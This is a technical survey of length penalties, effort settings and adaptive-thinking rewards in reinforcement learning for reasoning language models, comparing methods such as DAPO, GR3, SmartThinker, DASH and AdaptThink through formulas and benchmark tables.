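DAPO gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracts a penalty that grows gradually as a response nears the length limit, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. This softens the cutoff, where one extra token can turn a sound response into a failure. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and the gradual penalty later added another 3 points. The penalty isn't applied to responses of ordinary length, so it does little to reduce waste on easy questions.

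Moonshot AI's reward for Kimi k1.5 compares each response with the others in its group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give it as an extra term $\lambda S_i$, where

$$S_i=\begin{cases}0.5-\dfrac{|o_i|-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}} & \text{if right}\\[6pt] \min\left(0.5-\dfrac{|o_i|-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},\,0\right) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

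Here $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Short answers receive a bonus only if they are correct.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only right answers:

$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|o|-m}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to the same question, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, a right answer of any length scores higher than a wrong one. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model with a similar penalty, whose coefficient adapts during training.

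Two other designs try to penalize length less on hard questions. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), whose formula appears earlier, penalizes each token less on questions the model rarely solves. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a right answer of $|o|$ tokens a reward of $1+\alpha/|o|^{\gamma}$. With $\alpha=4$ and $\gamma=0.5$, going from 300 tokens to 600 lowers the reward by 0.07, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01.

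L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, lets the user set the target. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it adds an instruction such as "Think for n tokens" to the prompt. In its exact version, the reward then falls with the distance from the target in either direction:

$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]-\lambda\,\big|\,|o|-n\,\big|$$

ThinkPrune, by Hou and colleagues, has no length term at all. It lowers the cap in stages, from about 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Li and colleagues' own method, GR3, divides the reward by an amount that grows with length relative to the group's average $\bar\ell$:

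$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\alpha\,|o|/\bar\ell}$$

The table below applies these rules to the four responses from the earlier example.

| Rule | A (right, 500) | B (right, 1,000) | C (wrong, 1,000) | D (wrong, 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5, $\lambda=1$ | 1.50 | 1.36 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| ALP, $\beta=0.0001$ | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
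| L1, target 1,000, $\lambda=0.0002$ | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| ThinkPrune, cap of 800 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GR3, $\alpha=0.33$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the length of wrong answers discourages long, rambling failures, but it can also reward giving up. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.0003, a wrong answer of 100 tokens scores −0.03, which is higher than the −0.2 for a right answer of 4,000 tokens. Li and colleagues found that adding a length penalty to the reward shortened responses rapidly and hurt task performance at every strength they tried. Training with Kimi's length reward collapsed in their experiments, although Moonshot had used it successfully. They instead multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length, so a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. They show that when rewards are only 0 or 1, this is equivalent to penalizing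 length in right answers alone. The two methods differ when rewards can fall in between, such as scores from a learned judge.

### When a tiny penalty pushes as hard as a large one

Suppose every response in a group is right and each pays $\lambda$ per token. The rewards are $1-\lambda|o_i|$, their mean is $1-\lambda\bar\ell$, and their standard deviation is $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the lengths, $s_\ell$. GRPO's advantage is then

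$$\hat A_i=\frac{-\lambda\left(|o_i|-\bar\ell\right)}{\lambda\,s_\ell}=-\frac{|o_i|-\bar\ell}{s_\ell}$$

When every answer in a group is right, the length penalty's coefficient cancels because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Four right answers of 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens earn rewards from 0.95 down to 0.85 with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, and from 0.9995 down to 0.9985 with a penalty of a millionth per token. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 in both cases. Software usually adds a very small constant to the standard deviation, so the effect does fade when the penalty is tiny enough. Training discourages the right answer of 1,500 tokens more strongly than it discouraged the wrong answers in the original example, whose advantages were −1.

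The same arithmetic that made Zhou and colleagues' tiny reward per token so powerful also undoes ALP's main idea. ALP is meant to penalize length least on questions the model never solves. But when every response in a group is wrong, the penalty's small size cancels out, and training pushes the model toward shorter responses at full strength on those questions. DAPO avoids this problem by discarding groups that are all right or all wrong.

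Li and colleagues used GRPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.2. This twentyfold difference hardly changed the length of responses to MATH-500, which averaged 1,349 tokens at 0.01 and 1,265 at 0.2, compared with 5,788 after plain GRPO. Accuracy was 76.0% at 0.01 and 60.5% at 0.2, compared with 87.2% after plain GRPO.

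Li and colleagues attribute the damage to a different division, the one by $s$ inside the penalty. When a model answers an easy question in nearly the same number of tokens every time, $s$ is tiny, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. The penalty therefore shortens answers to easy questions sharply, while answers to difficult questions, whose lengths vary more, stay long. Consistent with this, responses to AIME 2024 still averaged about 10,000 tokens. Both divisions probably contributed to the damage.

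Arora and Zanette avoid the first one. They compute the advantage as a response's reward minus the average reward of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ keeps its meaning and they could produce a family of models with different response lengths. After only 100 training steps, their 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, 30% fewer on MATH with 1% lower accuracy, and 16% fewer on AIME 2024 with slightly higher accuracy.

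Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, first train for accuracy. In a shorter second stage, they add $\lambda(1-|o|/L_{\max})$ to the reward, where $L_{\max}$ is the cap, but only when every response in the group is right. This is where the cancellation happens, so $\lambda$ has no effect on the advantages, and a smaller value would not weaken the push toward brevity. Average accuracy on five benchmarks still rose from 55.3% to 56.1% in that stage while responses got shorter. Like Wu and colleagues' outlier truncation, the method applies no length pressure to questions the model sometimes fails. A strong push toward brevity seems much less dangerous on questions the model already gets right than on those it is still learning.

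### When a long right answer gets a negative advantage

In a group that mixes right and wrong answers, the coefficient does matter, and too large a value can turn training against correct work. Suppose right answers pay 0.0001 per token and wrong ones pay nothing:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| right, 500 tokens | 0.95 | +1.04 |
| right, 1,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.92 |
| right, 8,000 tokens | 0.20 | −0.75 |
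| wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.51, and the long right answer earns less than that. Training therefore now makes every token of that answer less likely, more than half as strongly as it does for the wrong answer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, work out how large the coefficient can be before this happens. Let $R_{\text{len}}$ be each response's length term, which is zero or negative for right answers and zero for wrong ones, and let $p_{\text{err}}$ be the share of wrong answers. Every right answer keeps an advantage of at least zero if

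$$\lambda\le\frac{p_{\text{err}}}{\text{mean}(R_{\text{len}})-\min(R_{\text{len}})}$$

In the example, the length terms are −500, −1,000, −8,000 and 0, with a mean of −2,375, so the limit on the coefficient is 0.25/5,625, or about 0.000044. At that value the long answer scores 0.64, which equals the mean score. SmartThinker always uses the largest coefficient allowed. If every answer is right, $p_{\text{err}}$ is zero, so the penalty is also zero. This is the opposite of Song and Zheng's choice. GR3 also discards such groups. Li and colleagues prove that when all the answers are right, no positive penalty can keep every advantage above zero, because the advantages must average to zero.

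SmartThinker charges only for tokens beyond an estimated best length. It treats the lengths of all responses as a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and those of the right answers as another with $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. If $\sigma_1^2>\sigma_2^2$, the chance of being right peaks at

$$\ell^\star=\mu_2-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma_1^2/\sigma_2^2-1}$$

If all responses to a question average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, a response is most likely to be correct at 4,200 tokens, assuming both sets of lengths are normally distributed. With eight responses per question, this is only a rough estimate.

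The negative sign matters less than the gap between rewards, because subtracting a different baseline doesn't change the average update. In the example, a correctness reward alone puts the long right answer 1 point above the wrong one, and the length penalty cuts that gap to 0.2. If a hard problem takes 8,000 tokens, the model gets little extra reward for solving it. Lowering the coefficient to SmartThinker's limit widens the gap to 0.64.

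Hu and colleagues tested a fixed coefficient on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 60.7% before training to 57.5%, while the full method raised it to 61.9%. The fixed coefficient also made responses 30% shorter than the full method did, so the loss may come from stronger overall pressure to shorten responses rather than from the sign of any advantage. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also find fixed penalties hard to tune. They treat length control as a constrained optimization problem, with a penalty that adapts as the model improves.

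### Accuracy and tokens, before and after

*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a run with a short cap and no length reward, a comparison that most other papers lack. The table shows this run beside the other results. "Before" means the model before the additional training, except for ALP, where it means a matched run without the penalty.

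| Method | Model | Test | Accuracy | Tokens | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, run by Ling and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 54.7% → 48.7% | 12,816 → 9,721 | 2K |
| Ling and colleagues' penalty | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 54.7% → 55.7% | 12,816 → 9,056 | 2K |
| ALP | Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 19.5% → 24.7% | over 12,000 → about 6,600 | 16K |
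| SmartThinker | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | AIME 2025 | 69.2% → 71.7% | 21,662 → 13,761 | 8K |
| ThinkPrune, all three stages | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 24.2% → 16.7% | 15,199 → 5,010 | 4K to 2K |
| ThinkPrune, first stage | DeepScaleR | five math sets | 52.4% → 53.4% | 5,118 → 4,004 | 4K |
| L1, maximum-length version | DeepScaleR | five math sets | 52.4% → 48.0% | 5,118 → 1,828 | 4K |
| Plain GRPO, no length reward | DeepScaleR | five math sets | 52.4% → 53.6% | 5,118 → 3,775 | 4K |
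| GR3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 52.4% → 60.1% | 13,213 → 7,923 | 16K |
| Plain GRPO, no length reward | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 52.4% → 57.1% | 13,213 → 11,079 | 16K |

The clearest losses in accuracy come from the largest cuts in length. As ThinkPrune's cap tightened from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 22.5% to 20.0% and then 16.7%. On the easier MATH-500, it fell only from 84.1% to 83.3%. *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a commercial model, with the long-reasoning version scoring 77.5% on AIME and the short-reasoning version 60.8%, but 96.2% and 94.6% on MATH-500. These results are what you would expect if nearly all the extra length is wasted on easy problems but some of it is needed on hard ones. They also fit the earlier finding that accuracy usually peaks at a middle length.

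According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), length penalties also tend to make accuracy collapse suddenly as responses shrink, often early in training. One remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty only to the questions the model already answers most reliably.

Accuracy gains also need careful interpretation, because extra training can raise accuracy by itself. GR3 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.7 points, but plain GRPO on the same problems raised it by 4.7. SmartThinker's 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 is also small, equivalent to three more correct responses out of 120.

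### How much a short cap does by itself

Methods for shortening reasoning usually start from a model trained to write up to 16,000 or 24,000 tokens, then continue training it under a cap of around 4,000. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether the lower cap alone could explain the shorter responses. They trained DeepScaleR with plain GRPO and a 4K cap, rewarding only correct answers. Responses to five sets of mathematics problems got 26% shorter, compared with 22% for ThinkPrune's first stage and 19% for LAPO, which has an explicit length reward. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases.

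The cap works as a hidden length penalty. When the team cut the original model's correct answers of up to 8,000 tokens to a maximum of 4,000, about 29% failed the check, mostly because they had lost only the boxed answer or the last few steps. Training under the short cap therefore penalizes good reasoning along with the excess, and accuracy became unstable and drifted down later in the run. The reported scores come from a saved version the team chose for its combination of accuracy and length on AIME 2024, one of the five test sets.

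The tests also had a limit of 8,000 tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether any ability was lost. DeepScaleR scores 33.8% on AIME 2024 under that limit and 43.1% in its developers' own tests, which allow more tokens. Plain GRPO raised the score under the 8,000-token limit to 38.8%. Part of that gain may come only from more responses finishing within the limit, and the result doesn't show how the two models would compare under a higher one.

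Even so, the study weakens many claims about length rewards. SmartThinker trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 had averaged 21,662 on AIME 2025, so the cap could account for much of the drop. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ThinkPrune's first stage, which is effectively just a cap, reached 61.0% with 4,802 tokens, and SmartThinker reached 61.9% with 5,169. Ling and colleagues' cap of 2,000 tokens could have had a similar effect, since their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,629 even on grade-school problems. Wu and colleagues' outlier truncation had the same weakness.

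Two results are more reliable. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara and colleagues chose a 16K cap that cut off fewer than 10% of responses at the start of training, and adding ALP still roughly halved response length. Li and colleagues also used the same cap for GR3 and plain GRPO. On MATH-500, plain GRPO lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 with no change in accuracy, while GR3 shortened them to 1,764 and raised accuracy from 92.1% to 94.0%. A length reward can therefore remove text that a cap leaves in place, and over half of the text on the MATH-500 problems was unnecessary.

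In the control run, plain GRPO shortened responses on AIME problems, where many had been close to the length cap, and lengthened them on the easier sets, where the cap wasn't a constraint. This is what we would expect if habits spread from hard problems to easy ones.

Wang and colleagues keep the short cap but try to stop it from penalizing good steps. They split each response at blank lines and measure the model's confidence in each step by the average log-probability it gave the step's tokens. In correct responses, the 30% of steps with the lowest confidence get an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce them. In failed responses, the 30% with the highest confidence get zero, so training doesn't discourage them. Average accuracy rose to 54.5% with 3,407 tokens. Choosing the steps at random gave 53.4% with 3,455 tokens, so choosing them by confidence may help accuracy a little but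 has almost no effect on length.

### A method that would not reproduce

Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), by Shrivastava and colleagues, has no penalty either. It samples a large group of responses and trains the model only on the shortest. Nohara and colleagues tried the simplest version on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, keeping the 8 shortest of 16 responses. Responses got longer, and late in training they were longer than under DAPO's loss with no length control. GFPO had seemed to work at first only because the software was averaging lengths after discarding the long responses.

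They think GFPO failed because its filter also throws out long wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid them. If GFPO kept the three shortest of the four responses in the earlier example, it would drop D, the 4,000-token failure, and D would get no negative advantage. This explanation is plausible and agrees with Liu and colleagues' argument that weak penalties on long failures let responses grow, but it is still a hypothesis. The failure also doesn't rule out GFPO's other variants, such as ranking responses by reward per token.

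### Targeting lost answers instead of length

In July 2026, Lee, Dai and colleagues proposed DASH in *Know When to Stop*, a method that targets harmful reasoning rather than long reasoning. It looks for answer drift, where a response states the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They argue for ignoring length because wrong responses behave differently from right ones even at the same length. Among a 4-billion-parameter model's shortest responses to AIME 2024, the wrong ones contained 14.6 recalculations of already known numbers per 100 words, compared with 4.9 in the right ones.

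DASH finds each place where the response commits to an answer, with phrases such as "the answer is", and cuts the text into segments there. GRPO gives every token the same advantage $\hat A$. DASH gives tokens after the first stated answer

$$a_t=\begin{cases}+|\hat A|\,d & \text{if the segment ends in a right answer}\\ -|\hat A|\,w(t) & \text{if it ends in a wrong one}\end{cases}$$

The factor $d$ starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model reconfirms a right answer, so repeated checks receive less and less credit. The factor $w(t)$ rises from 1 to at most 3 as a segment leading to a wrong answer continues. Text before the first stated answer gets a small positive advantage if the response later drifts. DASH also gives drifting responses partial credit in the reward, with more credit the sooner they end after losing the right answer.

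Suppose Response D states the right answer at token 600 and a wrong one at token 4,000. GRPO gives each of the 4,000 tokens an advantage of −1. If $|\hat A|$ is still 1, DASH gives the first 600 tokens an advantage of about +0.1 and the rest an advantage that falls from −1 to −3. The model learns to keep the reasoning that led to the right answer and avoid the later text that led to the wrong one. DASH needs only the answer key to do this.

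Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B on 16,500 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 55.7% before training, 58.1% with Dr. GRPO and 59.5% with Dr. GRPO plus DASH. Adding DASH changed average length by only 0.03%, but phrases announcing a change of approach appeared 41% less often. Training with GRPO plus a simple bonus for short correct answers lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.5% to 58.5%. DASH also improved on plain GRPO by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and by 4.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

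DASH raised Dr. GRPO's score on AIME 2024 from 62.2% to 65.3% but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 47.5%, contrary to the claim in the paper's conclusion that DASH has the best AIME 2025 accuracy. It also needs answers that software can find and check in the middle of a response, so it suits mathematics better than most other work. Still, if accuracy can rise with no change in length, then harmful reasoning and merely wasteful reasoning are partly separate problems, and a per-token penalty is an imprecise way to reduce harmful reasoning.

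### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They may be unusually easy to shorten because they may have copied more padding than a model would develop through its own reinforcement learning. SmartThinker cut the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's token use on MATH-500 by 48% while accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.6%, which is mildly reassuring. Wu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model also kept its accuracy under their milder cap. OpenAI claims that its newest models do better on demanding tasks with fewer tokens, which suggests that large models can improve while reasoning at shorter length, but not that a length penalty caused the change.

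Training a model to reason more briefly in one subject also shortens its reasoning in others, and sometimes lowers its accuracy there. After training on mathematics alone, SmartThinker's 4-billion-parameter model used 24% fewer tokens on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and 27% fewer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while accuracy rose by 0.3 points on each. In Wang and colleagues' run with only a short cap, tokens on graduate-level science questions fell by 69%, far more than on mathematics, and accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%. A habit of brevity learned on problems where it was harmless can evidently spread to questions where it lowers accuracy, just as a habit of checking can spread to problems that don't need it.

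A program can check the answers to all of these tests. Hu and colleagues note that the effect on open-ended questions is hard to assess. If shorter reasoning left out a consideration, the omission would be easiest to overlook on those questions.

### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

The usual rewards don't depend on the wording of a chain of thought, so they give the model no incentive to keep it readable. When training also penalizes length, a private shorthand that still leads to the right answer gets a higher reward than a longer, clear explanation.

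Shortening sometimes makes the text easier to read. Ling and colleagues show a problem about two friends raising $200 at a car wash. The original model used 265 tokens, solving the problem once in its reasoning and again in the visible answer. In 54 tokens, the trained model added the two amounts, subtracted the total from $200 and stopped. SmartThinker also seems to have made reasoning more direct. When DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the text of responses to 50 MATH-500 problems, the share it labeled pivotal reasoning rose from 6% to 16%, and the share spent on alternatives fell from 87% to 77%.

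In a worse case, Li and colleagues asked the model they had trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. Its whole chain of thought was "7cos90 -2i sin90=0-2i", and it answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i. A reader can see that something went wrong, but not what the model was trying to do. Ling and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in TokenSkip, which trains models on reasoning with the less important tokens removed and often produces text without conjunctions.

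This evidence consists of single examples and machine-generated labels. A proper test would give people shortened and unshortened reasoning and measure how often they find the mistakes. Li and colleagues themselves warn developers to watch for over-shortening in safety-critical work, where someone may need the full reasoning to verify an answer.

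## Letting the user or the model decide how much to reason

Instead of shortening every response, a developer can keep long reasoning available and try to use it only where it helps. Something then has to decide which questions need it, usually before anyone knows the answer. Current systems do this in four ways:

| Arrangement | What decides | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | the user | how much one model reasons |
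| Router | a separate program | which of several models answers |
| Hybrid model | the user, with a switch | whether one model reasons before it answers |
| Adaptive thinking | the model itself | whether to reason, and sometimes for how long |

Developers often combine these approaches. A hybrid model can also have effort settings, and a model can only learn to choose between two modes if it can already use both. *HRBench* (2026) also describes systems that start in one mode and switch partway through if something in the response triggers the change.

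### From switches to effort levels

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Users could choose a near-instant answer or extended thinking, and programmers could cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) argues that one model should handle both modes because people use a single brain for quick answers and careful thought.

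Alibaba's Qwen team followed with Qwen3 in April. Its documentation describes a thinking mode for mathematics, code and complex logic and a non-thinking mode for general chat. By July the team had gone back to separate models. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reported that Qwen dropped the hybrid after talking to its community, and judged that hybrids were not worth the difficulty of training them. Qwen made the new thinking-only model reason at greater length and recommended the model for highly complex problems. *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models* shows that a later generation again lets users turn thinking on or off.

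When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on things like how hard the question seemed and whether the user had asked it to think hard. Effort settings, which let users choose how much a model reasons, have since become common. The GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 came in three sizes with five or six settings each, according to Raschka.

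The same effort label can mean different things in different models. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business data tasks, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash treat "medium" as "high", while Qwen 3.8 Max treats "extra-high" as "high". An agent's effort setting can also change how much it plans and how many tools it calls.

### How developers train effort settings

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate example responses at each effort level. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned three levels this way, with a different marker to open the reasoning at each. Response length was fairly steady at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort, perhaps because the model was adjusting to the difficulty of the question. OpenAI's open models take a keyword such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions that precede a conversation. According to the *gpt-oss-120b &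 gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a higher level makes the average chain of thought longer.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a full recipe for reinforcement learning. The prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and the reward includes a length penalty that depends on it:

$$r^{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\exp\left(-\frac{b-b_{\min}}{\tau}\right)$$

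In this formula, $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ sets the scale for measuring length, and $C_{\max}$ is the most points a response can lose. The penalty rate for length is $k_0$ at the lowest effort level used in training, $b_{\min}$, and $\tau$ sets how quickly that rate falls as effort rises.

If $b_{\min}$ and $\tau$ are both 25, $k_0$ is 0.2 and $L_{\text{norm}}$ is 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token chain of thought loses 0.2 points at effort 25, 0.07 at effort 50, 0.03 at effort 75 and 0.01 at effort 100. One model therefore learns to write under several penalties per token, each with its own best length.

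DeepSeek compares each response only with others at the same effort level. It subtracts their mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty doesn't cancel out when every answer is correct. With the numbers above, two correct answers that use 5,000 and 15,000 reasoning tokens get advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 at effort 25, but only +0.005 and −0.005 at effort 100. Dividing by the standard deviation would make them +1 and −1 at both levels.

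DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, which correspond to effort levels of 50, 75 and 100. Programmers who run the model themselves can also choose levels not used in training, which produce behavior between that of the trained levels.

Sun and colleagues report that Kimi K3's training penalizes responses that exceed a token budget set for each problem, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. For the earlier DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists with different length penalties and then trained one model to imitate them. Most of these methods reward a particular length, so they don't guarantee that a model will solve every problem at a higher setting that it solves at a lower one.

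Training with a length penalty also seems to stop the steady growth seen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with an effort input and a linear length penalty. The mix of training data changed five times, but from about halfway through the run, the median response length varied by less than 5% whenever the mix was held fixed. Over the last fifth of the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, still rose from 35% to 41% at an effort setting of 512. So reinforcement learning can keep improving a model without making its responses ever longer, though the data changes make it hard to attribute the stable length to the penalty alone.

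### What higher effort buys

These are average scores on the 210 tasks in *Argo-Bench* that each model completed at every effort level:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |

Each increase in reasoning effort improved the scores of all four models. Going from low to medium effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.8 points, more than the next two increases combined. The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model, since GPT-6.1 Sol at extra-high effort beat GPT-6 Astra at high effort.

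Higher effort also costs more on tasks that don't need it. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, and the agent's calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold.

Some of the extra work at higher effort was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. But turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily save money. Even on tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved both ways, it cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as with low effort, because it made about four times as many calls and each call reprocessed the growing record of its work.

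Higher effort seems to help mainly on hard questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on 160 questions about the best explanation for something. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third that people found hardest, but gave no advantage on the easiest third. At both effort settings, the model tended to write more on questions that took people longer to answer, so a fixed setting still lets it adjust its length somewhat.

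### AdaptThink: a bonus for skipping the reasoning

The three views of why responses grow lead to different predictions about whether a model can learn to choose when to reason. If long reasoning is a skill, a model should learn to reserve it for questions where it raises accuracy, provided that training also includes practice at answering without it. If the training loss causes the growth, weighting responses by length should also distort the model's choice of mode, and better weights should fix this. If responses grow because habits spread, reasoning should also appear in the non-reasoning mode.

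Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed in *AdaptThink* that long reasoning is unnecessary on easy problems. They made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B skip its chain of thought by closing the reasoning section as soon as it opened. On the three easiest levels of MATH-500, the model was about as accurate as with full reasoning, and on the easiest level it was slightly more accurate.

Their goal is to skip reasoning as often as possible without losing accuracy:

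$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E\left[\mathbb 1[\text{skip}]\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[R(x,y)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\left[R(x,y')\right]$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y$ is the trained model's response to question $x$, and $y'$ is the original model's. To make this trainable, the team turns the constraint into part of the reward, which gives the advantage

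$$A(x,y)=\delta\,\mathbb 1[\text{skip}]+R(x,y)-\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's average accuracy on the question and $\delta$ is a bonus for skipping, usually 0.05.

Suppose the original model solves a question 90% of the time, and the current model solves it 92% of the time with reasoning and 88% without. With a fixed bonus of 0.05 for skipping reasoning, the average advantage is +0.02 with reasoning and +0.03 without, so training favors skipping. On a harder question that the original model solves half the time, the current model might succeed 55% of the time with reasoning and 20% without. The advantages are then +0.05 and −0.25, so training favors reasoning. Skipping reasoning on the first question lowers accuracy by 2 points compared with the original model, so the method trades some accuracy for brevity and doesn't strictly enforce the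 accuracy constraint.

The original model almost never skips reasoning, so ordinary sampling would give it no short responses to learn from. The team therefore forced half of the training responses to skip reasoning and the other half to start reasoning with a word like "Alright". The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model and test | Before | After AdaptThink | Responses that skip reasoning |
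|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, grade-school problems | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 83.1%, 480 tokens | 86.9% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 tokens | 82.0%, 1,782 tokens | 76.8% |
| 1.5 billion, AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 tokens | 31.0%, 6,679 tokens | 40.4% |
| 7 billion, grade-school problems | 87.9%, 682 tokens | 91.0%, 309 tokens | 99.6% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 tokens | 92.0%, 1,875 tokens | 76.6% |
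| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 tokens | 55.6%, 8,599 tokens | 6.3% |

With no bonus ($\delta=0$), the smaller model skipped reasoning on 70.4% of grade-school problems, 50.0% of MATH-500 problems and only 0.2% of AIME problems, and its average accuracy rose by 5.5 points. This is what we would expect if the first view is right, because the model learned where to reason from a reward for right answers alone. A bonus of 0.05 reduced token use further but cut the accuracy gain to 2.4 points, and a bonus of 0.1 left the model slightly less accurate than it was before training.

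The bonus also rewards a model for skipping reasoning on questions it always gets wrong, with or without reasoning, because skipping earns 0.05 and reasoning earns nothing. That would explain why the smaller model skipped reasoning on 40% of problems in AIME, the hardest of the three sets, while the larger model, which can solve more of them, skipped it on only 6%.

Skipping reasoning accounted for only part of the saving. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller model's average response fell from 1,724 tokens to 1,055, although it skipped reasoning on only 16.4% of questions. If those questions were typical, skipping would have saved about 250 of the 669 tokens, so the rest must have come from shorter reasoning on the other questions.

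### Thinkless: one token against thousands

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a model to choose between a long and a short response with its first token. They first taught R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to imitate long responses from DeepSeek-R1 and short ones from an ordinary mathematics model, each kind beginning with its own mode token. Reinforcement learning then gave a correct short answer 1 point, a correct long answer slightly less, and any wrong answer −1.

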